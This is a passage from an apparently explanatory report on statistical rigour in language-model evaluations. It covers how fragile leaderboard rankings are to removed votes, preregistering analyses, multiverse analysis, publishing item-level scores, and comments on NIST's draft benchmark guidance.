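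The study concerns models used to label human texts, not models being tested for their own abilities or biases. Its results apply best to evaluations in which a model grades the answers and an analyst compares groups or systems. The grader's errors can also be related to what is being compared in these evaluations, as when a judge favours its own answers. Bean and colleagues found that 17% of benchmarks used a model as a judge for at least some of their scores. The results apply much less to multiple-choice tests with an answer key, where no model assigns labels. The 31% depends on the study's tasks, hypotheses and models, so even for evaluations with a model as judge, it does not estimate how many published conclusions are wrong.

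### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression that gives each language model a score θ:

chance that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined how few votes need to be removed to change the model in first place. Because trying every set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculation is exact, so every change of rank they report is real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

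On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because each vote moves a model's score roughly in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model had a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win would have raised it.

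| Ranking | Judges | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result means the top two models were practically tied, which a confidence interval for the gap between them would normally show too. The basketball result supports this reading, because the best teams are hard to separate even though there is no doubt about who won each game.

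The share of votes that must be removed to reverse a lead measures the size of the lead, whereas a p-value also depends on the number of votes. If one model wins 5,200 of 10,000 votes against another, its lead is four standard errors, and reversing it requires removing 401 of its wins, or 4% of the votes. If it wins 502,000 of 1,000,000 votes, its lead is also four standard errors and the p-value is the same, but removing 0.4% of the votes would reverse it.

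Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench contains only six models, and a wide gap between the best two would have the same effect. Comparing the same pair of models on both platforms would help separate these explanations.

### Plans fixed in advance

Choosing an analysis before seeing the data is the most direct protection against choosing it for its result. A plan for a model evaluation should name the models and versions, the prompts, the scoring rule, the main comparison and the family of tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* adds the unit of analysis and a stopping rule, which states when data collection will end. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, planned a fixed set of 36 comparisons. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination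 of model and prompt and reporting them all, so that researchers cannot select among them afterwards.

Evaluators may be unable to follow their plan if a prompt that looked sensible produces answers that the grading software can't read, or if a company withdraws a model halfway through the study. They therefore need to run a small pilot first and report any later departure from the plan. It is also harder than in a clinical trial to verify that the plan was written before the results were seen, because an evaluator can run a public benchmark privately in an afternoon, look at the results and then register a "prediction". Registration is more convincing when the evaluator couldn't have seen the data, for example because the model or the questions had not yet been released.

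Critics often object that exploratory work needs freedom, because nobody can list in advance every way a new model might fail, and an evaluator who notices a strange pattern should pursue it. The usual reply is that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and don't present their p-values as tests of a prediction. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for their rerun of two models with reasoning switched on.

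Evaluators can also confirm an exploratory finding more easily than most psychologists. They can explore one half of the items and test the finding on the other half, although the standard error of the final test will be about 1.4 times as large as with all the items. Writing new items for the test avoids this increase. Rerunning the original items is not enough, because if a few odd questions produced the pattern, they will produce it again.

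### Reporting every reasonable analysis

When several analyses are equally defensible, the evaluator can run them all and report every result, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. In the invented example with 24 analyses, the six that keep all the models might give the following gaps between two groups, in percentage points, each with a standard error of 1.5.

| Prompt | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
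|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

A paper that reported only the top-left result would claim a significant gap of 4.1 points. Across the full table, the gap averages 2.0 points and nearly disappears under the third prompt. An evaluator who sees this variation can look for its cause.

Two of the six results are significant, but this fraction is not the probability that the gap is real. The analyses share most of their data, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. To test them together, the evaluator can randomly swap the group labels within each item, repeat all 24 analyses, and do this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these runs with at least as many significant results as the real data.

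Each analysis included or left out needs a justification, because poor analyses can make a solid effect look fragile, and leaving out inconvenient ones can hide that an effect is fragile. In *AMEL*, for example, an analysis that kept the duplicate rows from a software crash would be an error, not a reasonable alternative.

The amount of extra work depends on which choices vary. Using three prompts instead of one requires three times as many answers from the models. Once the answers exist, comparing four subsets of models or applying a second scoring rule takes almost no extra work, unless the second rule requires people or another model to grade everything again.

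### Item-level scores and the NIST draft

If evaluators publish the score for every item, readers can pair models' scores on the same questions, cluster related items or look for duplicates, as Keough did. Huang and colleagues could identify the two decisive votes only because Chatbot Arena had released individual votes.

Releasing everything may expose private information in users' prompts and lead developers to train on the questions, deliberately or not. An evaluator can reduce both risks by publishing scores with item numbers and cluster labels but without the text. Readers can still compute paired and clustered standard errors, but they can't check whether the questions are good or the grading is correct.

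The US government's advice on these points is in NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of AI institutes, still referred readers to that draft in July.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to a draft that covers uncertainty from both the random generation of answers and the choice of items. The draft warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format or an agent's environment, which can change the results. It advises evaluators to document their settings, consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full records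 of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

Princeton University wants the final version to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, with results reported for each task. Its researchers used five runs per task in their study of 14 models. A model that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks has about the same average score as one with a 70% chance of solving each task. Over five runs, however, the first model solves 70 tasks in every run, while the second solves only about 17 in all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The first model's failures are also easier to deal with, because its users can learn which 30 tasks to give to someone else.
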